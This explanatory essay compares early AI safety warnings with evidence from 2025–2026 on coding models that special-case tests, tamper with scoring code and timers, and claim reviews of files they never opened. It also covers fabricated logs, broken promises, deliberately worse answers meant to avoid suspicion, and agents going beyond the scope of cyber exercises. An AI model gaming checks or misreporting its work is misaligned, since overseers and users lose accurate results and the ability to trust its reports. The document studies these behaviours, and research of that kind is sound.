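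On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the prompt told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Their rates stayed above 85% without the words about passing the tests, which suggests they weren't just obeying one of two contradictory orders. When the prompt told the models to stop and report a flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to abort and call for a human reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. METR's instructions only told o3 what not to do. A model may be much less likely to cheat when it has an acceptable way to give up, which fits what Anthropic saw after repeated failures.

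ImpossibleBench gives the clearest evidence that leading models of 2025 would, knowingly or unknowingly, write code to satisfy a wrong test. Its percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, where most tests are right and an honest solution usually exists.

### How often do current models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests at the start of December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test. Together they give this picture:

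| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough. The 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, so developers evidently have a lot of control over how often their models cheat.

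Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also much broader than test special-casing. It includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The 62.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash fits its code to the tests in most programming tasks.

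In other experiments from 2026, cheating on tests was still easy to bring about. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. The early warnings were mostly about what training does to a single model and did not cover cheating that spreads by example.

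In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and withheld another. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs, instead of translating any program it received.

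The gap between the two sets of tests can reflect ordinary coding errors as well as gaming, because features that work separately may fail together. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in smaller models, while Zhong and colleagues mostly found more cheating in stronger ones. Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but that they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

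Researchers may not need hidden tests to catch blatant cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents easy opportunities to hard-code answers or edit the test files, and both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly cheated. A language model that read the agents' work was highly effective at spotting the clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

### Did rewarding results cause it?

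All of this shows that models cheat on tests. The warnings also included an explanation of why models would cheat, and that explanation needs a different kind of evidence.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models. In three pairs, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, reinforcement learning had turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. In the fourth, both models could reason, and one had further training that included reinforcement learning. All the training used automatically checked tasks, including mathematics and code.

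The researchers gave the models eight settings in which they could benefit from gaming the task. In the two programming settings, built on LiveCodeBench, one of the tests was wrong, and a model counted as gaming the task if its code passed that test as well as the correct ones. In another setting, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than the first. On average across models, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without code and by 301% in the settings with code. A 301% rise is roughly a quadrupling, so a model that had gamed 5% of coding tasks would now game about 20%.

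Some of this increase probably reflects ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. The developers had also changed other things between the two models in the fourth pair. Still, the rate rose most in the kind of task that developers had used for training, as one would expect if models had learned the habit there. Anthropic's account of its own model and the controlled experiment with train puzzles by Helff and colleagues lead to the same conclusion, so the warnings were right about the cause.

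### Where the warnings came close

Ought wrote in April 2022 that systems trained on outcomes would eventually game their evaluations. A test suite is an evaluation, so the statement covers special-casing, but it also covers corrupted sensors, captured institutions and anything else that affects a score. A reader in 2023 would have learned from it to distrust outcome-based training, but not what to look for in a coding model.

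Cotra's essay is far more detailed and includes software among the tasks. But it doesn't mention unit tests, and Alex mostly deceives people, whereas special-casing exploits an automated check. A developer who followed Cotra's main examples and trained human raters to resist flattery would not have strengthened the three weak leap-year tests.

Cotra's essay describes tampering more closely, and its *Appendices* cover it in detail, although Cotra thought that opportunities for it might be rare. They were common on RE-Bench because o3 had access to the scoring code.

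Karnofsky came closest. The imaginary AI in his essay corrupts the development environment to make its code look better, which is almost exactly what o3 did when it switched off accurate timing. The example is only a sentence or so in a long essay, and it describes tampering rather than special-casing, but Karnofsky got the task, the behaviour and the reason for it right.

DeepMind advised using outcome-based feedback only for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. This advice also applies directly to special-casing, because test suites are nearly always incomplete, but DeepMind did not apply it to code.

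Cotra's claim that Alex games its reward because it understands how people score it is harder to judge. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task was what the user had intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. In 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, tested what o3 does when people want one thing and a grading program rewards another. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grading program rewarded, and increasingly so as training went on. This fits Cotra's account better than the idea that models find shortcuts by chance.

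But Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks less like Alex. A model seeking the highest score in every task would have little reason to try several honest solutions before special-casing the tests. Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever worked in similar situations explains this behavior at least as well, because special-casing had often succeeded in training when honest attempts had failed. Thinking for longer also had only a weak effect in the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. All six models they tested this way gamed tasks somewhat more with high reasoning effort than with low, but each did so less in at least one setting.

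### Bug fixing before language models

People built systems that optimized code to pass tests long before they trained language models to do it. In 2009 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GenProg, which repairs programs by trial and error. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The tests are its only specification of what the program should do. It makes many variants by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the program, favours the variants that pass more tests, and continues until one passes them all.

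GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 55 bugs. The overwhelming majority of the patches only deleted functionality. Some of the tests checked only whether the program finished without an error, which is easier for a program that does less. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

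In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues published *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used GenProg and a similar tool to repair programs with one set of tests, then judged the results with an independent set. The repaired programs were unlikely to do better on the independent tests than the faulty originals. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break something as to fix it. The researchers called this overfitting and found that novice programmers did it too.

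This work describes special-casing more closely than any of the later warnings. It attributes the behaviour to a search that is guided only by tests and exploits the test suite. It also shows that the behaviour requires no intelligence. *SpecBench* uses essentially the same detection method 11 years later.

Two stories about GenProg had even reached the AI safety literature, through Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples. In one, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. In the other, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing.

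Language models later showed a milder form of the problem, writing wrong programs that still passed the tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, DeepMind's Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) checked how often this happened with existing tests. From each collection of problems, they took 50 that a model had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each. 60% of these programs were wrong in APPS and 30% in OpenAI's HumanEval. For their own collection, they created many extra tests by altering the existing inputs, which cut the share from 62% to 4%.

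DeepMind also excluded problems from its AlphaCode evaluation if all their tests expected the same output, since a model could pass by always printing YES. That is the simplest form of test special-casing, and the paper appeared two months before Ought's post. But DeepMind was worried about measuring AlphaCode's ability accurately. It used tests to filter and judge the programs, not to reward the model that wrote them, and most of the wrong programs were presumably real attempts to solve the problem.

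By the end of 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode paper had shown that common test suites accept many wrong programs, and Uesato and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had advised against training on outcomes when the measure of success is incomplete. Anyone who read both papers could have concluded that a model rewarded for passing such tests would learn to write wrong programs that pass.

### Was the prediction cheap?

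Reinforcement learning agents had long exploited their scores, and GenProg had exploited test suites. One could therefore object that predicting the same of language models in 2022 required no special insight and deserves little credit.

The objection is mostly right about special-casing, and Cotra's own essay supports it. Special-casing comes from automated rewards, and she thought many researchers already accepted that those were dangerous. So the danger that became obvious first was the one she considered least controversial.

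The warnings may not have convinced everyone. In December 2024 DeepSeek still described checking by fixed rules as resistant to manipulation, though it may have meant only that rules are harder to fool than learned reward models, which is reasonable. Google DeepMind, whose researchers had published the best-known account of specification gaming, later released the model with the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. This is only weak evidence that the prediction was surprising, because companies can know about a problem and still decide that fixing it isn't worth the cost or delay.

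The warnings are better judged by what they added to the lists. A developer in 2023 who planned to reward a language model for passing unit tests could have learned from GenProg to write more tests, keep some of them hidden and be suspicious of programs that do too little. DeepMind's advice about complete measures leads to much the same precautions.

Cotra's essay would have added a reason to expect trouble even from a model that understands the task perfectly. The CoastRunners boat and GenProg did not understand their tasks, so someone who had read only about such cases might reasonably have hoped that a model able to read the instructions would do what they meant. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the problem to get harder as systems improved, but Cotra explained how understanding could make it worse, because a model can use what it knows about the scoring to get a higher score. o3 could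 say that its plan was not what the user wanted, and METR's explicit instructions made almost no difference to what it did.

A developer who took the essay seriously would also have protected more than the tests, by putting the scoring code where the model couldn't read or change it. Better tests remove most of the shortcuts that a model merely stumbles on, but a model that has learned to look for whatever raises its score may then exploit the timer, the grading function or the file of correct answers. METR's experience with RE-Bench suggests that protecting the scoring code would have been worth doing. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, although it also made models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks.

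Cotra expected a capable model to carry the habit from one task to another, whereas GenProg starts from scratch with every bug. The 43% rise in settings unrelated to code supports her prediction, though it is far smaller than the rise in coding settings. None of these texts gave an estimate of how often a model would cheat or in which year it would start.

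## How closely did they describe models that overclaim?

Overclaiming works only if a person or a grading model believes the false report, whereas special-casing tests can work even if no one reads what the model writes. Cotra's argument is mostly about fooling the people who give the reward, so it fits overclaiming better than special-casing.

### A prime number and a MacBook

Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested an early version. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues published the results as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The version they tested couldn't run code, but it often claimed that it had. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number and claimed to have generated and checked it with a Python program. After the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 wrote that it had miscopied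 the output. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

Besides giving an ordinary wrong answer, the model falsely claimed to have checked the number with a Python program. That claim did extra damage because it gave the user less reason to check the number.

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or fabricated past experiences. An automated monitor that read o3's reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of its responses in a representative sample of real use, although some of those cases were minor.

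### Reviews of unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming without having to guess what a model intended. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to vet a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers then compared the agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

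Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Only 19.6% admitted it. The results for five of the models show how differently they misled their readers:

| Model | Runs that reached every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: didn't mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
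|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had reached every file missed 32.4%.

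These rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) gives a better idea of ordinary work. Among real coding sessions in a public dataset, 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling, meaning one that was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one such case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision.

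### What Cotra and Byrnes expected

Cotra came close to naming the behaviour in 2022. She listed making people think that Alex "did a better job than it really did" as one of Alex's sources of reward. She also expected Alex, once released, to earn reward by "changing records to make it seem that outcomes are good".

An experiment in *Why do models task game*, a 2026 study of models' motives for gaming tasks, produced a small version of this. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contained it. When the researchers told the model that a grader would check its log of guesses for a systematic search, it cheated about as often as before, but in 26 of the 45 cheating runs it put made-up data in the log. In a separate version, the model had to write a summary of its method, which would count towards the grade.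 In 46 of 50 cheating runs, the summary described a legitimate search and did not mention the file.

Still, Cotra's essay contains no example of a model that reports running a test it never ran. Her everyday examples are about seeming hardworking, kind or politically congenial. The made-up records appear later, when copies of Alex are running a data centre that people no longer understand. A reader in 2022 could have inferred from the essay that a coding model would exaggerate its work, but Cotra didn't draw that conclusion herself.

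Byrnes's prediction, unlike Cotra's phrase, specified when to expect false reports. In 2023 he predicted that a model whose proposals go to human auditors would begin by explaining clearly why each step was a good idea. The explanations would gradually become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, and then into "outright disinformation in cases where the auditors can't check for themselves". o3's imaginary Python program fits that condition, because the user saw only the number.

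There are two reasons not to give Byrnes full credit. He was describing explanations of what a model proposes to do, whereas overclaiming is about what it has done. The two overlap in a long project, where the case for the next step often rests on what the model says it has found so far. More importantly, he expected disinformation as a side effect of process-based training, the proposed remedy, so his prediction can't count as evidence that outcome-based training in particular was dangerous. He did get the mechanism right, and it is the same under either method whenever a grader reads an account of the work and can't verify it.

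DeepMind's trace error, in which a model reaches the right answer through a wrong step, resembles overclaiming less closely. The wrong step is visible in the written reasoning, and the model hasn't reported work it didn't do.

### Error, imitation or reward?

Models might overclaim for at least three reasons. They might be mistaken about what they did. They might be imitating people, who usually test a program before saying they tested it. Or training might have rewarded them for impressive reports because the graders couldn't see the work they described.

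Simple error explains the overclaiming least well. In the file reviews, the agent's context contained a record of which files it had opened. After GPT-OSS-120B had dodged a check on a piece of code, the researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. In 92% of cases it noted in its reasoning that the answer was no, but it told the user this in only 33%.

Some overclaims are probably mistakes, though. Chowdhury and colleagues pointed out that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had found the prime, it may have just given a plausible explanation. An agent that delegates work can also repeat a helper's false claim without checking it.

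Imitation explains the strangest claims well. One user described o3 claiming to have spent a weekend on documents that it had read in 36 seconds. A person might naturally say this, but it is hard to see what reward it could earn, since nobody is more satisfied with a slower assistant. OpenAI also lists deceptive text in the training data as a possible source. However, Chowdhury and colleagues found false claims about running code more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its ordinary GPT models. Both kinds learn from human writing, so imitation alone doesn't explain the difference.

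That leaves reward, which has the most support. OpenAI wrote that models may learn to trick "fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward. Halstead and Westover considered a model that a user has told to follow a particular method. They reasoned that if the reward model has no access to the model's reasoning, it will, other things being equal, score an answer highest when the model claims to have followed the method, whether or not it did.

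A confident lie about a wrong answer may be penalized more than an admission of doubt, so lying should be most advantageous when the model can be fairly sure of the answer without doing the work. Halstead and Westover tested this with a program for finding prime factors. When they added a comment saying that the input was prime, OpenAI's o3-mini became more likely to lie about how it had reasoned. A model that was merely confused about its own actions would have no obvious reason to respond like this.

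Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that judges took confident closing messages as evidence that an agent had finished, even when the system's state showed that it hadn't. On a set of everyday app tasks, agents that explicitly signalled completion did so falsely in 75.8% of their failures.

The best evidence comes from a change in the reward. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. Compared with o3, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive responses much less often:

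| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of the earlier model's responses and about 2.1% of the later model's. The models differ in other ways too, so the change in rewards may not explain the drop. Even if it does, that wouldn't prove that the earlier rewards caused the behaviour. But the result fits the idea that earlier training gave models too little reason to admit failure.

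The improvement didn't carry over to every kind of task. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after making this change, and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. OpenAI's training tasks were impossible, while the file reviews were only long and tedious.

### Does anyone have to be fooled?

Cotra and Byrnes both assumed that a false report earns reward by deceiving whoever reads it. A small invented example suggests that a false report can earn reward without deceiving its reader.

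Suppose that a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, and that only the tests determine the reward. Eight attempts pass, and all eight end with a message that the program works. Of the eight that fail, four end with the same message and four admit failure. Under DeepSeek's formula, every passing attempt gets an $A$ of 1 and every failing one gets −1. The average for the confident message is

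$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 4 \times (-1)}{12} \approx 0.33,$$

while the average for an admission of failure is −1. The false claims earn nothing, since a failing attempt gets −1 whatever the message says. But admissions come only with failures, so training pushes them down every time, and a model that doesn't separate the cases carefully will drift towards announcing success by habit.

Smyth and colleagues suggest something similar as one of two possible explanations. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training could not have taught them the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. The difference would show up only later, on tedious tasks. Their other explanation, which resembles Cotra's, is that graders prefer a convincing summary to an honest account of what is missing. They tested neither explanation. A good test would follow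 the train-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues and train two otherwise identical models, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that sees everything the model did.

Models' written reasoning often looks more like habit than a plan. In *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek's V4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds. In one run it never measured a time below that limit, but it reported that the standard benchmark had met it. When the researchers replayed the last step 100 times, the model made up measurements in 38 replays. Its reasoning contained no plan to deceive. Across many models, typical reasoning before a misleading report was as bland as "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers suspect a habit learned through training against reward models. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, reasoned openly about what graders could and couldn't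 detect, much as Cotra expected of Alex.

The warnings were probably right that the reward was the main cause, and they were right that it matters what a grader can see. They overemphasized deliberate deception, at least for some models, and left out the possibility that a model might learn to make false reports from the way people talk about their work.

### Closer than for special-casing

Cotra and Byrnes anticipated overclaiming more specifically than anyone in the safety debate anticipated test special-casing. Between them, they described models making their work seem better than it is to the person scoring it, in cases where that person can't check. The nearest equivalents for special-casing were DeepMind's general advice about incomplete measures of success and Karnofsky's sentence about tampering.

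The difference follows from Cotra's decision to concentrate on human feedback. What a model writes about its program doesn't affect unit test results, but it often affects how people respond. Anyone who asks how a capable model could get a better score from a person will soon think of exaggeration, which students and employees also use. To get a better score from three unit tests, a model would have to exploit gaps in the tests, which Cotra had little reason to think about.

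The warnings added more to what developers could already have known about overclaiming than about special-casing. GenProg was an exact precedent for special-casing, but it wrote no reports and had no human evaluator to impress. The closest precedent for overclaiming on Krakovna's list was the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Developers needed an argument like Cotra's to get from that example to a model that exaggerates its work in words.

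Cotra wrote about human raters, but the argument also seems to apply to automated raters that read what the model writes. Like a trusting manager, the judges in Advani's study mistakenly believed what the model wrote.

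## What did the warnings get wrong about how gaming would appear?

Cotra described what gaming would look like in more detail than anyone else, so her essay offers the most to check. It differs from the record on what models would fool, how much they would need to understand, how visible the gaming would be, which forms would come first, and when gaming would appear. Some of these predictions were mistaken, and others were closer to misplaced emphasis. For example, most of the graders that models have gamed since 2025 were test suites, timers and answer keys, which are cruder than a trusting manager.

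### Wrong answer keys instead of wrong people

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical model, Alex, that would earn more reward by agreeing with a mistaken rater than by telling the truth, as it would have if the medieval Church had rated its answers. A later case matches this closely, except that the mistake was in an answer key. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a task with a wrong published answer that was used to train Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model knew the answer was wrong but suspected that it would still earn the reward, and reasoned correctly that an honest answer would score lower.

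Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, would have reasoned the same way, but the remedy is different. Cotra expected Magma, the company training Alex, to run out of wiser raters, whereas anyone who spots a wrong answer key can correct it permanently. The error may still go unnoticed, because automatic scoring is meant to save people from reading the answers.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found several examples of agents gaming the grader when it used a language model to search the logs of its own agent tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Hiding some of the tests is a standard precaution against special-casing, and extracting information about them undermines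 it.

Cotra's mistake was about how developers would train powerful models. She expected human feedback to be "especially important", but for mathematics and code, developers turned to automatic checks. She did warn in a footnote that fully automated rewards were even riskier.

### Less understanding than a dog has

To play the training game, a model has to know how people score it. Cotra placed this kind of knowledge on a scale from video game characters through GPT-3, mice, dogs and schoolchildren up to Alex. A dog can understand that it is less likely to get into trouble for stealing food when nobody is watching, but a model doesn't need even that much understanding to write `return year == 2000`.

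Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives another example. A model can learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped without ever reasoning about how developers score its work.

Cotra knew about this simple kind of gaming. She wrote that existing models often found unintended ways to earn reward, but that the results were mostly harmless and easy to correct with human feedback or adversarial training. She was wrong mainly about how soon developers would eliminate simple gaming, and less about what gaming requires. Less than three years later, Anthropic found special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only partly removed it before launch.

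Models have since acquired some of the understanding she had in mind. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic's system cards. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily gamed tasks differed from those of other tasks, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

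These findings are much better evidence for Cotra's account than any number of cases of models hard-coding answers, because a model that only finds shortcuts by chance would not need a representation of the grader. But the findings come from 2026, after simpler gaming had already become a nuisance.

### Misbehaviour in plain sight

In Cotra's story, Magma's ordinary safety work removes the everyday failures. Alex is dangerous partly because Magma then sees no reason to hold it back.

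The leading models of 2026 did not behave like Alex. In an exercise described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even so, Alex would not have taken these actions where testers could see them.

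*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in another study, all five models UK AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when the testers asked. The testers did not prompt any model to cheat. UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

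More mundane failures have persisted too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues' *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents reported on files they had never opened. Letting agents hand work to helpers increased how many of the files they covered but did not fix the misleading reports.

Cotra had called everyday safety problems "crucial bottlenecks" for making a model commercially viable, but a coding agent that cheats on some of its tasks can evidently be useful enough to sell. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* also reported, and OpenAI still released it.

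Automatic scoring may also help explain why these failures lasted. In Cotra's account, a person notices that Alex has deleted a codebase and takes reward away. A program that checks only whether the tests pass gives full reward even to an agent that broke something along the way, so training for good conduct has to work against training for results.

These cases count against Cotra's expectation that ordinary safety work would get everyday behaviour under control before models became far more capable. They don't refute her prediction about how those far more capable models would eventually behave.

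### Nobody can flatter a timer

The *Appendices* call tampering with records and scores "more speculative" than exploiting people's biases. But METR caught o3 tampering with scoring programs in 2025, only a few months after Anthropic's report on special-casing.

Cotra's reasons were that tampering would alarm people who discovered it, and that softer manipulation might usually be easier. Neither reason applies when the grader is a program such as a timer, which can't be alarmed or flattered. If the tests are also too thorough to special-case, a model has few ways to raise its score without doing the task other than tampering with the scoring system.

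Cotra's ordering may well hold where people give the reward. Højmark and colleagues relay a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like o3, the model bypassed the scoring system, but it also considered what a person might think, as Cotra expected of Alex.

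Cotra helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026, she wrote that she had not expected so many agents to cooperate, or to go to such lengths to manipulate the records of their actions. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

### A lull and a return

Cotra expected models to start playing the training game, responding to incentives as calculating people do, once their understanding and planning resembled a smart human's rather than a small animal's. Ought and Byrnes also described gaming increasing as systems became stronger.

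Gaming appeared less evenly than the warnings predicted. By 2020, it was familiar in game-playing agents and in tools like GenProg. In 2022, Cotra described human feedback as an easy correction for most known cases. Developers then began training reasoning models on automatic checks, and by 2025 gaming had returned, in products that people used for work. By late 2026, it had become much rarer in some models. The return seems to have followed the change in training at least as much as any gain in ability, since GenProg had special-cased its tests with no understanding.

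Cotra did not describe ordinary gaming that fades and then comes back in better models. Her essay does describe one quiet period, in which researchers train bad behaviour away and gradually stop finding any. If the models have only learned to conform to the tests, that period ends when they see a chance to take over.

Gaming also appeared in less capable models than Cotra had in mind. Alex can automate scientific research, which o3 could not do in 2025. This is good news, because researchers have been able to study the problem in models that are far from able to take over. Cotra had expected little from experiments on the models of 2022, but four years later researchers used much more suitable models to examine one of her central claims.

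### Would the model keep its promise?

Cotra's claim that punishing bad behaviour would only "change the nature of the game" is hard to test just by watching a model. If training punishes lying, a model that has become honest will tell the truth, but so will one that has merely learned that lying lowers its reward. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about its reward and see whether it still tells the truth.

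Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. The documents covered only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate behaviour described in them.

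Putting these claims in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model might not believe them, or might take them for a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

It would also not have been enough to describe only what the grader wants. A model that cares about pleasing people might reasonably assume that people want whatever the grader rewards. This happened in the researchers' early experiments, and it is why they set the grader against somebody else. If $R$ is how often a copy does some particular thing, they measured

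$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - R(\text{grader against, leadership for}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the leadership.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without the tool. The researchers gave this test to two versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run:

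| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, but much less honest when it believed that it wasn't. Before seeing any of the documents, it had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Changing its beliefs about the reward was therefore enough to make it keep its promise nine times out of ten. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the model had become trustworthy.

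The results were similar in a second test, where the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers also tested matters of taste, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the degree to which the model favored one side changed comparatively little. Training seems to have made the model more responsive specifically to the grader.

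To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training and were not the model OpenAI released. The trend's size varied between tests, and the researchers could not rule out that something else in the documents pushed the models towards one side. More importantly, the experiment changed the models' beliefs without punishing any behaviour. Højmark and colleagues suspect that punishing misbehaviour may also just update a model's beliefs about what earns reward. They cite preliminary support from earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

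Another of their experiments used a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one question of coding style, this version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Practice at gaming had made the model pay more attention to what it believed the grader wanted, whereas Cotra expected that understanding the reward would lead a model to game it. The effect was much smaller in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had absorbed the cheating less deeply. If the pattern holds more widely, simple shortcuts like `return year == 2000` matter more than Cotra's essay suggests, because rewarding enough of them could produce the general habit that she feared.

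### One extra sentence in the prompt

If punishing a model for cheating only changes how it cheats, the model should cheat less when it thinks people are checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small test of this. The models worked in an environment that deliberately included a temptation to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave.

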